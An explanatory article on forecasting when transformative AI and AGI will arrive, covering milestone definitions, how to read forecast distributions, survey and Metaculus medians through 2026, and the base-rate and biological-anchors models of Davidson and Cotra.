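# Timelines to transformative AI and what progress in language models says about them

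## What counts as transformative AI, and what does a timeline state?

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A timeline to TAI is a forecast of when it will arrive, expressed as a probability distribution over dates. It gives the probability that TAI arrives by 2030, by 2040 and so on, and usually some chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Many forecasters predict when AI will reach a narrower milestone on the way, such as outperforming a company's programmers, because such milestones are easier to define and recognise.

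Since about 2020, most of these forecasts have drawn on the progress of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. The forecasts differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, attributes part of the spread to disagreement about the technology and part to forecasters dating different events under similar names. Anyone comparing two timelines therefore needs to know which milestone each one dates, what conditions it assumes, and whether its headline year is a median or something else.

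### Transformative AI

The term comes from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the comparison with the two revolutions as a rough definition and then, because it left so much to judgement, added a more detailed one. AI can meet the detailed definition in any of three ways:

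- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit with driving such a transition.
- It can perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It can itself be the driving technology, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the second would quite likely meet the first.

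Both definitions concern AI's effect on the world rather than its resemblance to a person. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that older terms such as "human-level AI" imply that only human-like or very general systems deserve much concern. Karnofsky wanted to allow for AI with uneven abilities. A system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments could speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it were bad at many other things.

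The size of the change is easy to underestimate. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human wellbeing and power across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the changes during the Black Death and both world wars. He added that the foundation thought AI might make the full impact more or less inevitable by the forecast year, but did not necessarily expect that impact to have happened by then, a distinction that matters for every TAI forecast.

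Later forecasters wanted a numerical definition. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) describes the one his colleague Ajeya Cotra used, which counts AI as transformative if it makes gross world product (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year) grow by about 20–30% a year. Growth since 1900 has been about 3% a year, which doubles the economy every 20 to 30 years. At 30%, the economy would double in under three years. Davidson calculates that electrification in Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years at ten times the pace.

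Economists have kept Karnofsky's comparison but stressed the speed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) adds that the transition would occur "over a much shorter time period" than the earlier ones. The term has also drifted toward describing what AI can do. For a conference in September 2025, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, asked economists to imagine millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest human minds in nearly every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster. They wanted the economists to work out what such systems would do to growth.

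### Narrower milestones

The table lists the milestones from the least to the most demanding ability, with TAI last because it is defined by its effects. The first two milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Milestone | The bar | Could anyone tell on the day? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than give up AI for coding | Its managers could, roughly; outsiders would depend on their word |
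| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human team without AI | Less easily, since research takes months to prove its worth |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work; each forecaster sets the exact bar | Yes, if the forecaster named a test beforehand |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | One failed task refutes the claim; confirming it takes far longer |
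| Transformative AI (TAI) | AI brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Only in hindsight |

The AC and SAR milestones depend on whether a company would choose a workforce of AI without people over one of people without AI. A company could prefer the AI workforce and still gain a lot from keeping its staff, so neither milestone means that human work has become worthless. No company is likely to test the two workforces against each other, so someone has to judge which it would choose, and the people best placed to judge are its own employees.

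AGI is the most loosely defined of these terms. Sarma and colleagues list several thresholds that forecasters use for it. The one in OpenAI's charter covers most economically valuable work. A much stricter one requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. A third compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition and gives a score, which was 27% for GPT-4 (2023) and 57% for GPT-5 (2025). Under the loosest definition, AGI might come before a superhuman AI researcher, because most office work is easier than the best AI research. The order in the table is therefore only approximate.

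The definition of HLMI has changed from survey to survey, although the term looks more precise. An early version, which Karnofsky quotes, required AI to do most human professions as well as a typical person. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from late 2019, the requirement is "every or almost every task". The strict version in the table comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service. They also told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could arrive without anyone having lost a job to it.

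A second question in the same survey shows how much the wording matters. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The median for every occupation came almost 70 years later than the median for every task, although the two sound nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. Sarma and colleagues describe the occupation question as also requiring economic deployment, but that can't explain the gap, because both questions included the same instruction to think of feasibility. The surveys did not ask about AGI by that name, as *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* notes, so a headline about when "AI researchers expect AGI" is an interpretation of answers to questions that used other terms.

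TAI could come before AGI if a narrower system transformed science, or long after HLMI if nobody used the machines. Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasters conflate: a system first has the ability, probably inside the company that built it; businesses build it into widely used products; and the effects appear in productivity, jobs or national security. A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

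The gap between the first event and the third could be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. AI may well spread faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, though trying a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory. To automate a given share of the world's cognitive work, AI has to be good enough, and its owners also have to be able to run enough copies to replace everyone who does that work, according to an analysis from Open Philanthropy.

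Even TAI defined by economic growth would be hard to recognise as it happened. Statisticians measure a year's output only after it ends, and a burst of fast growth could have several causes. According to one of the conference papers that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, gross domestic product also misses free digital services and many quality improvements, so the figures might understate the change while it was happening.

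### How a language model is made

The systems whose progress forecasters extrapolate are language models. Developers build them in stages, and each stage has given forecasters something different to measure.

The first stage is text prediction. A developer takes a neural network, essentially a huge formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and runs it over a vast amount of text and computer code. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the network would have given a higher probability to the one that actually came next. A large model makes trillions of these predictions during training.

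The model's average error over these predictions is its *loss*. For a single prediction, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct fragment. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, a probability of one half gives about 0.69, and complete certainty gives zero. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Loss falls quite regularly as developers add compute and data, and researchers call the formulas they fit to this trend scaling laws.

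A network with only this training continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions or finish jobs, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the result, and the algorithm makes the steps behind high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from people's ratings. In mathematics and programming, a computer can score attempts by checking the final answer or running the program against tests, which lets developers train on very large numbers of tasks.

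More computation also helps after training. A model can write out its reasoning at length before it answers, or make several attempts and choose among them. This lets it solve harder problems without changing its adjustable numbers, but each answer costs more.

Finally, developers turn the model into an agent by surrounding it with software that gives it tools. The model issues a command to search the web, edit a file or run a program. The software carries out the command and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose the next step. This loop can run for minutes or hours.

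Researchers compare models using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark score reflects all of these stages, whereas loss mainly tracks the first. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at software engineering without improving its prediction of ordinary text, and the same model will score differently depending on how much computation and which tools the tester allows. Outsiders can estimate training compute more easily than they can measure ability. But Sarma and colleagues caution that the amount of compute does not determine what a system can do. Forecasts that start from compute therefore have to add an assumption about how compute translates into ability.

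### Reading the distribution

Forecasters usually summarise a timeline by giving its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The 10th percentile is the year by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance that the milestone will have arrived. The 50th percentile, or median, is the year by which that chance reaches 50%, and the 90th percentile is the year by which it reaches 90%.

An invented example shows why the choice of summary matters. Suppose that someone in 2026 thinks a milestone can arrive in only six possible years:

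| Year of arrival | Chance of that year | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031 | 25% | 35% |
| 2034 | 20% | 55% |
| 2040 | 20% | 75% |
| 2055 | 15% | 90% |
| 2090 | 10% | 100% |

The most likely single year is 2031. The median is 2034, the first year by which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The mean, which weights each year by its probability, is about 2043. Any of the three could fairly be called the year this person expects the milestone, and they span about twelve years.

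The mean is so late because of the last row. If that 10% were moved from 2090 to 2290, the mean would rise by 20 years, while the median and the most likely year would not change. If the last 10% stands for "never", there is no mean, which is a good reason to report medians.

A median can also move without the forecaster changing their mind. Suppose 2031 ends and the milestone has not arrived. The first two rows drop out, and the remaining 65% is rescaled to 100%. The 2034 row becomes 20/65, or 31%, and the total by 2040 becomes 40/65, or 62%, so the median moves from 2034 to 2040.

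Most real timelines have the same long tail to the right, because the milestone can't arrive in the past but there is no latest date by which it must arrive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed a number of them. One, from the public forecasting site Metaculus in October 2022, had a 10th percentile of 2025, a median of 2039 and a 90th percentile of 2193. The median was 14 years after the 10th percentile, while the 90th percentile was 154 years after the median. Those years are now badly out of date.

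Uncertainty about the speed of progress also lengthens the late tail of a timeline. If ten units of progress remain and the field covers one a year, doubling the speed saves five years, while halving it adds ten. AGI may also need several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen, and Epoch AI interprets the models with the heaviest tails as allowing for this.

Part of the tail comes from the statistical method. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a gamma distribution (a standard curve that starts at zero and trails off to the right) to each set, and averaged the curves. Epoch AI used the same family of curves to fill gaps in its tables. A 90th percentile from such a fit can depend more on the choice of curve than on anyone's considered view of the 22nd century. A survey median calculated this way is also the median of the averaged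 curve, which need not match a typical respondent's answer.

### Conditional forecasts

Many timelines are conditional on an assumption. Grace and colleagues told their HLMI respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", which rules out a war that destroys laboratories, for example. A forecaster may also date a milestone on the assumption that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, which ignores delays from regulation and deliberate pauses. Other forecasts assume that AGI will arrive before 2100 and estimate only the year.

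To get back to a plain probability one needs the chance of the condition, C, and a forecast for the case in which it fails:

P(by year *t*) = P(by *t* if C) × P(C) + P(by *t* if not C) × P(not C)

A forecaster might give an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival year of 2050. The median means that, if AGI arrives before 2100, there is a 50% chance it arrives by 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so this forecaster thinks AGI probably won't arrive by then.

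The unconditional median is later, in the year when the conditional distribution reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, and there is no 90th percentile this century. When the two figures are medians from a panel of experts, the 40% is only approximate, because the expert with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other.

Davidson reasoned similarly about growth. He estimated a more than 30% chance that human-level AI will arrive early enough to raise growth to 30% a year by 2100, and a more than one-in-three chance that, if it does, such growth will follow. Multiplying the two gave him at least a 10% chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century.

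With the "technically feasible" condition, the second term is not zero, because a slower world can still reach the milestone. If the chance of an automated coder by 2035 is 60% at full speed and 20% with serious delays, and the chance of full speed is 70%, then the plain forecast is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 48%. Two people who agree on every technical question could still give forecasts on opposite sides of 50% because one of them expects governments or AI companies to slow development.

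## What dates do experts, forecasters and developers give?

In 2026, forecasters gave dates for AGI ranging from 2028 to the second half of the century, and some researchers think it is already here. Most of these dates are earlier than the ones people gave in 2022. The dates refer to different events, so the table below lists each one with its milestone and condition.

The longest series of forecasts comes from a survey of authors at leading AI conferences, run by the research project AI Impacts. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the fourth round, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the medians of all four. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good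 record of predicting current events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's dates for AGI.

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus and revise it later. The two Metaculus medians below come from the site's list of AGI questions in late July 2026. The table also includes a poll of researchers by the news outlet Cybernews, which Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports, and a statement by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic.

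| Who | When asked | Sample | Milestone | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 researchers | HLMI (every task) | Science continues without major disruption | 2061 |
| AI Impacts | June–August 2022 | 738 researchers | HLMI | Same | 2059 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 researchers | HLMI | Same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | HLMI | Same | 2042 |
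| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Same survey | Machines could do every occupation | Same | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | AGI: beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | Same | Same | 2047 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | "Weakly general AI" | None | August 2028 |
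| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | "First general AI system" | None | October 2032 |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 researchers | AGI: a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | None | 2029–2031 (the middle respondent's answer) |
| Amodei | February 2025 | One person | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | None | None given; "possibly" 2026 or 2027 |

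### Surveys of researchers

In 2016 the median date for HLMI was 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 it was 18 years away. Nearly all of the change came after 2022. The median date moved by only two years between the first two rounds, then by 12 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts draws a new sample each time. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) surveyed authors at two conferences, while the later rounds covered six publication venues. The series therefore compares different groups of researchers and can't show how many individuals changed their minds.

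The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues reported a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it samples. That matters because these researchers see new systems months before anyone else.

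The Cybernews poll is more recent but much smaller. Of its 103 respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Yet 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. These groups must overlap, so some respondents think the breakthrough has already happened or will come within five years. Because the sample is small and nothing indicates that it represents the field, the poll is better evidence that some researchers think AGI already exists than of how common that view is.

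### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and for the year in which they would agree. The forecast date therefore includes the time it takes to convince the panel.

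The median expert put the probability of AGI at 80%. If AGI does happen, experts give a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen lowers those figures to roughly 20%, 40% and 60%. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 then gives a median of about 2057, seven years later than the date in a headline such as "Experts expect AGI by 2050".

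The institute also asked the panel how AI's impact by 2040 will rank on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Level 10, a "technology of the epoch", is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave Level 8 a 35% chance, Level 9 24% and Level 10 11%. If Level 9 or above counts as transformative, they see about a 35% chance of TAI by 2040.

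This 35% is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may be because the 35% is an average, which a few very confident experts can raise, while the 20% comes from medians. The answers are also consistent with a view from the previous section, that AI could transform the world before it can do every job.

### Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions on AGI. "Weakly general AI" requires one system to pass a fixed set of tests. The "first general AI system" has a higher bar, which includes robotics and an adversarial Turing test, where human judges try to identify the machine.

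The medians for these questions fell in the early 2020s, a shift that Sarma and colleagues describe as from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. The fall then stopped, and some forecasts moved to later dates. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, compared dated forecasts from several people and groups. It found that the Metaculus community, Amodei and Peter Wildeford, a forecaster with a strong record, all moved their forecasts later between 2025 and 2026.

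jdinkla's personal compilation of forecasts gives a median of October 2027 for weakly general AI as of December 2025. By late July 2026, the median was August 2028. It had moved back ten months in a little over seven months, leaving the milestone about three months further away. Some of that shift reflects time passing without the event. Forecasters on these questions also have to guess whether anyone will run the exact tests the questions require.

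By contrast, FutureSearch reports that every individual forecaster it tracked who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

### Company heads and other individuals

Company heads tend to give the earliest dates and the vaguest milestones. Amodei thought a "country of geniuses", a large population of highly intelligent AI systems, would almost certainly exist by 2030. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years, AI could seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. The two predictions can both be right because holding an hour's conversation is far easier than doing original science, although critics accuse him of always putting the same event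 two or three years away.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be "a few thousand days" away. If that means 2,000 to 9,000 days, the date falls between 2030 and 2049. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new model, Astra, might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a *Bloomberg* article. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, disputed that Astra is AGI, and there is no agreed test to settle the question.

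Other prominent researchers expect a longer wait. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has said AGI is about a decade away. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has said it will take ten years or more, and he thinks language models are the wrong route to it.

The blogger Scott Alexander gave a more useful forecast, because he defined what he was predicting and gave probabilities for several dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately estimates the time from then until AI actually does half of knowledge work, with a 25% chance that it is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten.

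### How much the milestone matters

The wording of the milestone accounts for the largest measured difference between these dates. In the 2024 survey, the median date for the milestone covering every occupation was 56 years later than for the one covering every task. The gap had already shrunk from more than a century in 2022 to 69 years in 2023, mainly because the date for occupations started so late.

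It is hard to see how both medians could reflect a considered view. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger TheZvi asked whether respondents to the 2023 round really expect people to have AI that does everything better than they can, including AI research, and then leave it largely unused for generations. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, since both questions exclude it. Alexander does count adoption, and his median delay is only ten years, though he requires AI to do just half of knowledge work. The most likely explanation, which nobody has tested, is that many respondents did not work through what "every task" implies. Someone who thinks about occupations may picture a nurse or a plumber, and so remember physical and social work that "task" does not bring to mind.

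In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI" was about four years earlier than the one for the "first general AI system". This gap is a cleaner measure of how much a less demanding definition changes the forecast date, because both questions are on the same site and attract a similar number of forecasters.

The different definitions don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, allows failure at a tenth of the tasks in a job and lets the AI cost five times as much as a person. HLMI has to do every task, and more cheaply than a person. HLMI is harder in those respects, yet the researchers' median for it is 2042, while the LEAP experts' median for AGI is 2050, or about 2057 without the condition. LEAP's definition is stricter in one way, because it compares AI with 90th-percentile professionals, and the panel also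 has to agree that AGI exists. But a good part of the gap probably comes from who answered and how the institute and AI Impacts asked their questions.

### How the question is put

Forecasters can be asked for the year when there will be a 50% chance of HLMI, or for the chance of HLMI within 20 years. Someone with a settled probability distribution in mind would give consistent answers to both questions, but people tend to give answers that imply later dates when they are given the year and asked for the probability.

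Suppose a researcher is asked by what year there is a 50% chance of HLMI, and says 20 years from now. If asked instead for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the same researcher might say 30%, because 20 years sounds fairly soon and 30% sounds cautious. The second answer implies a median more than 20 years away.

AI Impacts asks some respondents one way and some the other, then combines the results (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing effects can shift the date given for the same milestone by 10 to 15 years, which is as large as the change in the HLMI median between 2022 and 2023. A single survey's median is therefore less precise than it looks. Framing does not explain the change between the two surveys, however, because AI Impacts used nearly identical questions in both.

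The forecasts also depend on how analysts combine the answers. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data. He pooled the answers about tasks with those about occupations, arguing that they concern almost the same thing, and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, whereas the published HLMI result was a 50% chance by 2047. He also found that taking the median of respondents' curves instead of the mean changed the combined forecast a lot, though he had very little confidence that this was an improvement. Using more flexible curves made almost no difference.

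### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

The Forecasting Research Institute asks several groups the same questions in its LEAP survey, which makes the survey the best evidence on how much the choice of respondents matters. The median dates that experts and superforecasters give for AGI are only three years apart. The institute also asked when AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

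Superforecasters used to be much more sceptical. In a 2022 tournament their median for AGI was 2081, although the definition was different.

Differences within a group can be larger than those between groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. A different selection of experts could therefore give a noticeably different median answer to the same questions.

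Selection also affects the groups that specialise in forecasting. Samotsvety (2023), a team of successful forecasters, required AGI to pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who could consult experts. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that Samotsvety's members are unusually interested in AI, which might incline them towards early dates. It also warns that a good record of forecasting near-term news may not carry over to a new technology decades away.

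Company heads expect AGI much sooner than the other groups do. The same review summarises their statements in January 2025 as a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, whereas the LEAP experts don't reach 25% until 2039, even assuming that AGI arrives this century. The gap of at least 13 years has several causes. Company heads see unreleased systems, rarely define AGI, and need investors and recruits to believe that their products will soon be extremely valuable.

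Nobody has measured how much the incentive contributes to company heads' early dates, but it doesn't fully explain them. Some academic forecasters without shares in AI companies also expect AGI soon, and Todd (2026) judged in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months. The incentive is a good reason to give company heads' dates less weight, but not to ignore them.

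Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies. The companies' staff may know more, or people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join them, and interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

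### How old the answers are

Survey results can be badly out of date when they are published. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in October 2023, but the journal version of their paper came out two years later. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated its median HLMI date of 2047 as the latest from a large survey. AI Impacts had already collected responses to a newer survey, which gave a median of 2042, but it didn't publish the results until September 2026, 21 months after asking.

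The series gives a rough idea of how far the median could move during such a delay. It moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two rounds. If it kept moving at that rate, it would move another seven years or so in 21 months, to about 2035.

That may be too much, judging by the 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters who answered the question about AI's impact by 2040 twice, about nine months apart. The experts' mean rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-level scale, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. People who had already thought about the question mostly made small adjustments during a period of very fast progress, so a new survey of researchers might well give a date between 2035 and 2042.

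## How were dates estimated from base rates and computing power?

Most of the dates in the previous section came from people's judgement. Shortly before language models became widely useful, two researchers at Open Philanthropy tried to calculate dates from explicit models. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, started from how often ambitious research projects succeed. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the computation needed to train a transformative model and when a developer could afford it. Their median dates were at least about 50 years apart.

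### Research as a series of trials

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research became a field, and received only a yearly note on how much effort had gone into AI and whether anyone had built AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no more than a person would cost. He asked how likely this person should think it is that AGI will be built by 2036.

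A standard starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success and initially assumes that every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). There had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of success was 1/66 for 2021 and about 20% for the 16 years to the end of 2036.

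The trouble with this rule is what it implies about 1956. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson replaced the 2 in the formula with a number that depends on how hard the project looked at the start. If *p* is the chance of success on the very first trial, then the chance on the next trial after *n* failures is

1/(*n* + 1/*p*)

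Laplace's rule is the case where *p* is one half. Davidson's central choice was 1/300, which makes the chance after 64 failures 1/(64 + 300), or 1/364. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is then

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That leaves 16/379, or 4.2%, as the chance of AGI by 2036. In general, the chance of success within the next *m* trials is *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1/*p* − 1). It reaches one half when *m* is 363, so this version of the model has a median of 2383.

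The result depends mostly on *p*. For comparison, Davidson listed 11 successful scientific and technological efforts, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for people's tendency to remember successes, he estimated *p* at 1/300 conservatively and 1/50 optimistically. Famous mathematical conjectures gave about 1/170, which is roughly the chance that an unsolved one is solved in a given year. Technologies that transformed work and society are so rare that he thought *p* should be below 1/130. He called all of these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a probability of 1.5% to 8.9% by 2036. His other choices mattered less. For example, starting the count in 2000 raises the central estimate only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

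The calculation also shows that 64 years without AGI is weak evidence against it, since those years lowered the estimated yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. According to Davidson, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Counting researchers and computation

AI research involved far more people in 2020 than in 1960, so Davidson tried a version in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. His estimate of *p* came from other fields, so for comparison he used a typical growth rate of 4.3% a year, the average for US research effort from 1930 to 2014. AI research had been growing at about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers.

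At 11% growth, each calendar year counts as about two and a half ordinary years of research (ln 1.11 / ln 1.043 ≈ 2.5). The 64 failed years become about 159, and the 16 years to come become about 40. The formula then gives 40/(40 + 159 + 299), or 8%. The probability rises because the extra future trials raise it more than the extra past failures lower it.

In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to train a single system. Davidson therefore had to estimate how much computation is equivalent to a given amount of research. Better methods had cut the computation needed for a fixed level of image recognition 44-fold in about the time that cumulative AI research took to double. Since 44-fold is about five and a half doublings, Davidson treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. This version gives a 7% chance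 of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run that year costs $100 million, and a 13% chance if it costs $100 billion.

He raised his central figure for this version to 15%, mostly by allowing for a much later start. If AGI was impossible until computers approached the processing power of a brain, the failures of the 1960s are not evidence about the chance of success after that point.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
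|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training computation | 2% | 15% | 25% |

Davidson gave the three versions equal weight, assumed a 10% chance that AGI can't be built, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

The model leaves out any evidence of how close AI is to the goal. Davidson thought this made its near-term figures too high, because the systems of 2020 were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the omission more likely makes them too low. If 2026 ends without AGI, six more trials will have failed and ten will remain, so the calendar-year estimate of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%. The calculation doesn't include anything language models learned to do in those six years. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for people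 to update with other evidence, and a lot of that evidence is now available.

### The biological anchors

Cotra took the opposite approach and modelled how a developer might actually produce transformative AI. She assumed that someone would train a very large neural network, and estimated the computation this would take from facts about brains and evolution. Her main formula multiplies three quantities:

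Training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *N*

*F* is the computation the model performs in one "subjective second", the equivalent of a second of human thought. A colleague estimated the human brain's computation at about 10^15 FLOP per second, and Cotra centred her distribution on 10^16 to allow for a less efficient artificial design. *H*, the horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds before the model gets useful feedback on what it did. *N* is the number of episodes of this length the model needs, and it grows with the model's number of parameters, the values adjusted in training. Cotra expected about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

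Her results imply that *N* is roughly 10^15. With a horizon of one second, training then takes 10^16 × 1 × 10^15, or 10^31 FLOP. With a horizon of 10^7 seconds, about four months, it takes 10^38. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from a second to several years was plausible.

A model can learn to write an essay by learning to write one good sentence after another, which gives it feedback within seconds. It is less clear that a model can learn to run a research programme this way, because natural selection may have shaped the human abilities involved over generations, with feedback arriving only after many years. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* reports that technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis, and that some thought the most important tasks would need only short horizons.

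Cotra split the neural-network estimate into separate anchors by horizon length and added three other anchors. The table shows the approximate computation for each anchor and the weight she gave it.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up | 10^24, before allowing for less efficient learning | 5% |
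| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback arrives within seconds or minutes | From about 10^31 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes hours or days | Between the short and long horizons | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes weeks to years | Up to about 10^38 | 15% |
| Genome | The model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but learns over long horizons | About 10^33 | 10% |
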